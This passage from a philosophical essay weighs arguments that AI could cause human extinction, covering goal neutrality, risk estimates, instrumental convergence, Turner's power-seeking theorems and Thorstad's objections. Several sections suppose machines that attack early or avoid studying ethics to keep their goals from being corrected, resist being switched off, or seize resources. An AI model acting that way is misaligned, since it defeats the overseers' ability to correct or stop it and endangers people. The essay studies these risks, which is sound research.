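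Humanity needs only one of these to work. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If a philosopher then showed that knowledge tends to improve goals, and this raised the chance of alignment to 90%, the chance of destruction would fall to just over 1%.

| Argument | Conclusion | What it needs to assume about goals |
|---|---|---|
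| Müller and Cannon's version | There is an existential risk | A superintelligence could have a dangerous goal |
| Bostrom | Catastrophe may be the default | Most goals it might have would be dangerous |
| MIRI | Extinction is the expected outcome | Current methods would very likely produce wrong goals |
| Carlsmith | AI disempowers humanity | Right goals are much harder to build in than wrong ones |
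| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | AI destroys humanity unless something prevents it | The goals of powerful systems don't prevent it |

### Some risk or a high risk

There is some risk of extinction if a dangerous goal could arise in a system people actually build and last long enough for the system to act on it. This could happen even if the tendency version of the neutrality premise is false. When the 100 laboratory systems drifted towards human welfare, five well-informed paperclip machines remained, and one might be enough to kill everyone. It could also happen if the stability version is false, as long as the machine acts before its goal changes.

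Häggström draws this modest conclusion from the argument, but he warns readers not to take "nonzero" to mean "very small". He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%, for reasons he sets out in a book.

An argument that extinction is very likely needs a further claim about which goals training produces. The possibility version of the premise can't establish this, because something possible may still be unlikely. One shortcut is to treat a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Yudkowsky pictures a huge map of possible minds, with all humans inside a tiny circle. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, accepts the random draw for the sake of argument, but thinks it is fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something chosen at random.

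Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne avoid this shortcut. They expect companies to train AI workers to promote the company's success over long periods, and because companies compete, these goals will put some machines in conflict with some people. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that nation states also make long-term plans, favour their own citizens and often come into conflict with foreigners, but it doesn't follow that they will destroy humanity. To show that they will, someone would have to explain how, perhaps by pointing to nuclear weapons and the people who control them. Svarc thinks the case against AI needs a similar explanation.

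The comparison with states is only partly comforting, because one of the main reasons states spare people is that they need farmers, workers and soldiers. A machine that could do without people would lack that reason. But Svarc is right that conflict alone doesn't establish that destruction is likely, and the mixed evidence from trained systems doesn't establish it either.

### Whether the correction would come in time

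Even if truth corrects goals, so that any machine that understands enough will give up making paperclips, people are safe only if the machine understands enough before it kills them.

There is no obvious reason to expect that order. A machine might need to be very good at engineering, strategy and persuasion to overpower people, but it might need to settle questions that philosophers have argued about for more than two thousand years to see that paperclips aren't worth making. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also point out that AI could threaten humanity without being more intelligent than people, if millions of human-level systems controlled much of the economy and many of humanity's weapons. Plenty of people have terrible goals despite their human-level understanding, so these machines might too.

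The length of the gap also matters. If a machine went from dangerous to corrected in a week but needed a year to prepare an attack, the correction would come in time. Very rapid self-improvement, which usually makes extinction seem more likely, would help here.

However, the machine might foresee the correction. If it expected to make fewer paperclips once it cared about people, it would have a reason to attack early or avoid studying ethics. It could also build a simple automatic factory that would keep running after its goals changed. Even Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it.

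Companies might also have reasons to keep their machines in the gap. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine very intelligent systems that leave Earth without harming anyone, and expect that AI companies would then go back to working on systems they could exploit. Something similar might happen if every machine above a certain level of understanding refused to do pointless work. A company that wanted paperclips would try to keep its machines just below that level, where they could already be dangerous.

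### How reliable the correction would have to be

Some invented numbers show how much a denial of neutrality would have to establish. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a superintelligence starts with a goal that would lead it to kill everyone. If it does, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that learning the truth corrects the goal in time. The remaining danger is

$$0.5 \times (1-0.3) = 0.35.$$

This is a large improvement, but a 35% chance of extinction would still be terrible. To reduce the original danger a hundredfold, to 0.5%, the chance of timely correction would have to be 99%.

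The figure of 0.3 could be the product of three probabilities. Perhaps there is a 60% chance that knowledge corrects goals at all, a 70% chance that, if it does, the corrected goals would spare people, and a 70% chance that the correction would then come in time. These multiply to about 0.29. For the product to reach 0.99, three equal probabilities would each have to be about 99.7%.

Hardly anyone is that confident about a disputed question in philosophy. The essay on Future Tuesdays gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true. If the correction depended on moral realism, someone who accepted that figure and was certain of every other step would still be left with a danger of $0.5 \times 0.15$, or 7.5%.

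These figures are for one machine. If companies built 100 of them, each with an independent 0.005 chance of keeping a deadly goal, the chance of at least one such machine would be

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39.$$

The chances would not be independent, because the machines might have similar training and learn the same truths. The other 99 might also stop the dangerous one. But if some new machines in each generation escaped correction, even a small risk from each could add up over a long period. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about human oversight, which would have to be almost perfect to protect people for thousands of years.

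### Where corrected goals could end up

Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, pictures every possible final goal as a point in a space. An AI that revises its goal moves through this space, and it may settle at a point where it stops revising. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could settle at most points. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truth and act on it, there is only one point where it could settle. The number of such points could also be somewhere in between, or zero if AIs never stopped changing their goals.

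People would not be safe just because an AI could settle on fewer goals than Bostrom thinks. If reflection eliminated 99% of possible goals, making paperclips could still be among the rest. Human safety depends on which goals survive and how often machines would reach them. Suppose five goals survive and only one favours humans. If 90% of machines would end up with that goal, the other 10% would still be dangerous. If the machines were split equally among the five goals, 80% would be dangerous.

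Häggström thinks that in such a world, researchers' main task would be to find out which surviving goals are desirable and to start each AI with a goal that would drift towards one of them. They would have less freedom to choose a machine's goal than if every goal were stable. But they might not have to get the starting goal exactly right, because a machine that started with a slightly wrong goal could drift to a good one.

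If learning more would lead every machine to the same goal, the designers' choice of goal makes no difference in the long run. If that goal is human welfare, even a badly designed machine would eventually become safe, though it might kill everyone first. But a machine that engineers had successfully taught to care about people would eventually stop caring about them if the goal is filling the universe with hedonium. Neutrality could therefore help designers who gave a machine the right goal, because the machine could keep that goal as it learned more.

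The surviving goals don't have to be moral. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that people could survive alongside machines that were indifferent to them, for instance because the machines cared only about obscure mathematics. But they doubt that indifference would be enough if the machines needed the same scarce resources as people, or resisted people's attempts to control them. So a denier who showed that all machines would come to care only about mathematics would also have to show that the machines would leave people enough land and electricity.

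### Sharadin on what helps a goal

Even if all three versions of the neutrality premise are true, the argument still needs a reason why a machine with a strange goal would kill people. Bostrom's reason is instrumental convergence, which several philosophers think is too weak.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. In one example, writing to either the head of department or the dean will get Artie a job, but writing to the college president won't. Writing to the head seems to promote Artie's goal, but it doesn't make the job any more likely if Artie would otherwise have written to the dean. Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only compared with some other action. Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

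Compared with taking nothing, taking an extreme amount of resources would promote almost any goal a machine might have, but the machine will rarely have only those two options. Similarly, almost whatever Brett wants, he has more reason to eat people than to eat poison, but this is alarming only if there is nothing else to eat. It would be more alarming if almost every goal gave a machine reason to take an extreme amount instead of a moderate amount, but Sharadin argues that this is false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

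Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. Being richer doesn't make the world any more like one in which you have bought the gum, so this view doesn't support Bostrom either.

The gum example is less convincing for a machine that tries to maximise its probability of success. If it has time to prepare, it might buy the store, hire guards and stockpile gum to raise that probability from 99.99% to 99.999%. The paperclip machine is a harder case for Sharadin, because it could always make another paperclip. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended in this way. Even when enormous resources would be useful, trying to get them may not be, because the attempt is difficult and could fail disastrously.

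The point about difficulty is weaker for a superintelligence, which might be able to take what it wanted at little risk. Gallow warns that nobody can say how bad the attempt would be for the machine without knowing what it dislikes. That is true, but a more capable machine should be less likely to fail, whatever it dislikes. The share of open-ended goals among all possible goals matters less than their share among the goals people give to machines. Companies, for example, want higher profits, and there is no fixed level at which profits are high enough.

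### Gallow on random desires

Gallow asks whether a rational machine is more likely to choose some means than others when nobody knows what it wants. The machine, called Sia, independently gives a random value to each way the world could turn out. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans with different expected results. With three or more plans, however, some can be more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three such biases.

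Sia is biased towards plans that leave less to chance. Suppose two plans each lead to a certain outcome, while a third leads to one of four other outcomes with equal probability. The third plan's expected utility is an average of four random values, and averages are less often extreme. If the values come from the same normal distribution, Sia will choose each of the certain plans about 36% of the time and the uncertain plan about 28% of the time. Gallow proves that with $n$ plans, the probability of choosing any particular plan is at least

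$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}},$$

which is 25% when there are three.

She is also biased towards having more choices later. If a different prize is available on each of ten days and she can take only one, she will take the first prize about 10% of the time. Otherwise she will wait, because one of the other nine is better.

The third bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between two outcomes, or change them and choose according to her new desires. In the simplest case, she compares two outcomes that she could reach with her present desires and one that she would choose with her new desires. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

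None of this makes human extinction the likely result. A plan to kill everyone might leave a lot to chance, since people would resist in unpredictable ways. Living with other agents might also give Sia more choices than living alone. Her bias towards later choices could even lead her to risk her survival. She might play Russian roulette if surviving each round gave her another choice and the safe option left her with none. A bias can also make an act more likely while leaving it unlikely overall. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

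A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that more control over the future is useful for most goals, so most machines would begin by acquiring things such as technology and resources. Gallow answered that more plans might begin this way, which would favour such a beginning, but that these plans might also leave more to chance, and it was hard to say which effect would be larger. The commenter then argued that comparing whole plans two at a time can hide what they have in common. Even if no single plan is favoured over any other, most of the best plans might start with acquiring better technology. For example, suppose a machine has ten days to build a tower, and its target is equally likely to be any whole number of bricks from 1 to 90. By hand, it can lay one brick a day, or ten in total. If it spends the first day building a crane, it can lay up to ten a day for the remaining nine days. It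 therefore needs the crane for every target above 10, which is 80 of the 90 possible targets.

The crane example supports the commenter as long as the machine cares only about the height of the tower. Gallow's Sia can also care about how the tower gets built, and might prefer to lay every brick by hand. People usually build machines for their results, so the commenter's assumption is more realistic. But building a crane is harmless, and the extinction argument needs a reason to expect machines to acquire power by destroying people.

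### Thorstad on theorems about power

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more formal result in 2021, which Thorstad examines. They define an agent's power as its average ability to collect rewards in future:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the agent's present state and $R(s)$ is its reward for being there. $V_R^*$ is the highest total reward it could collect from now on, including $R(s)$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the average is over the reward functions $R$ that the agent might have.

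Turner and colleagues showed that, in a precise sense, states with more options give an agent more power under most reward functions. Suppose a machine will end up permanently in one of ten states, including being switched off, and each state has a different reward. If you assign those rewards to the states in every possible way, being switched off has the highest reward in only a tenth of the cases. Turner and colleagues inferred that machines would tend to avoid being switched off, and conjectured that they would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

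Thorstad objects that a machine might avoid being switched off without wanting to disempower humanity. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and a machine might use that ability to save whales.

He also argues that if the threat were real, it might be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large collection of connected states in which the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland contained 91 states and there were 9 others, the same shuffling would put the best state in Dreamland 91% of the time. Most machines would then go there and stay. A defender could reply that a sensible machine would see that all those states are much the same, but then counting states is a poor way to predict what machines will do. However, a machine in a real Dreamland would still need electricity,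 so it might harm anyone who tried to cut off its supply.

Thorstad's other objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about the agent. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if you swapped the numbers, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more shufflings that favour crime, without making the person any more likely to be a criminal.

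This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a prediction, and it applies equally to Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, because training does not pick goals at random. But Thorstad's argument requires training to select values about as well as a decent upbringing does, and a defender of the extinction argument can reasonably doubt that it will.

Thorstad thinks the extinction argument needs many kinds of agent to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine with slightly wrong values might be similar. If it cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, nobody would be in danger. A dangerous machine would have to care far too little about people losing their power, or care so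 much about something else that this outweighed their loss. Svarc argues similarly that a father needs some power to look after his children, but not as much as he can get.

The paperclip machine gives people no weight, so nothing like Thorstad's respect for the law would restrain it. Instrumental convergence is much more plausible for single-minded machines than for agents in general. So the argument for a high risk depends heavily on how likely training is to produce a machine with an open-ended goal and almost no concern for people.

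Thorstad's working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which shares much of its text with the 2026 paper, adds what he calls the "wise fool problem". The theorems describe agents supposedly wise enough to defeat humanity, but represent them with models too simple to include reasons not to. This resembles Müller and Cannon's complaint about the Go machine, and a defender can again reply that a machine might understand such reasons without caring about them. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for this, but points out that the theorems assume it.

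### Extinction without a dangerous machine goal

Some routes to extinction don't require an AI with a final goal of its own. According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the two most salient ways powerful AI could destroy humanity are misuse by a terrorist group and an AI with the wrong goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also treats misuse separately from misalignment, and its examples of misuse include biological weapons and cyberattacks.

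A group that wanted everyone dead could use an AI system to help create a disease. The people would supply the goal, and the system could be a tool that only answered questions. Denying that truth is neutral between goals would help only if the system understood enough to object, could refuse, and could not be replaced by a simpler one. A program that predicts how a disease spreads may have no more reason to refuse than a calculator does.

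People could also lose control without anybody intending it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions earlier work on "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control of large systems it depends on, such as the economy, politics and culture. Companies and governments might let AI make their decisions to keep up with rivals that had done so. Each system could do what its users asked while people as a whole became less able to protect themselves.
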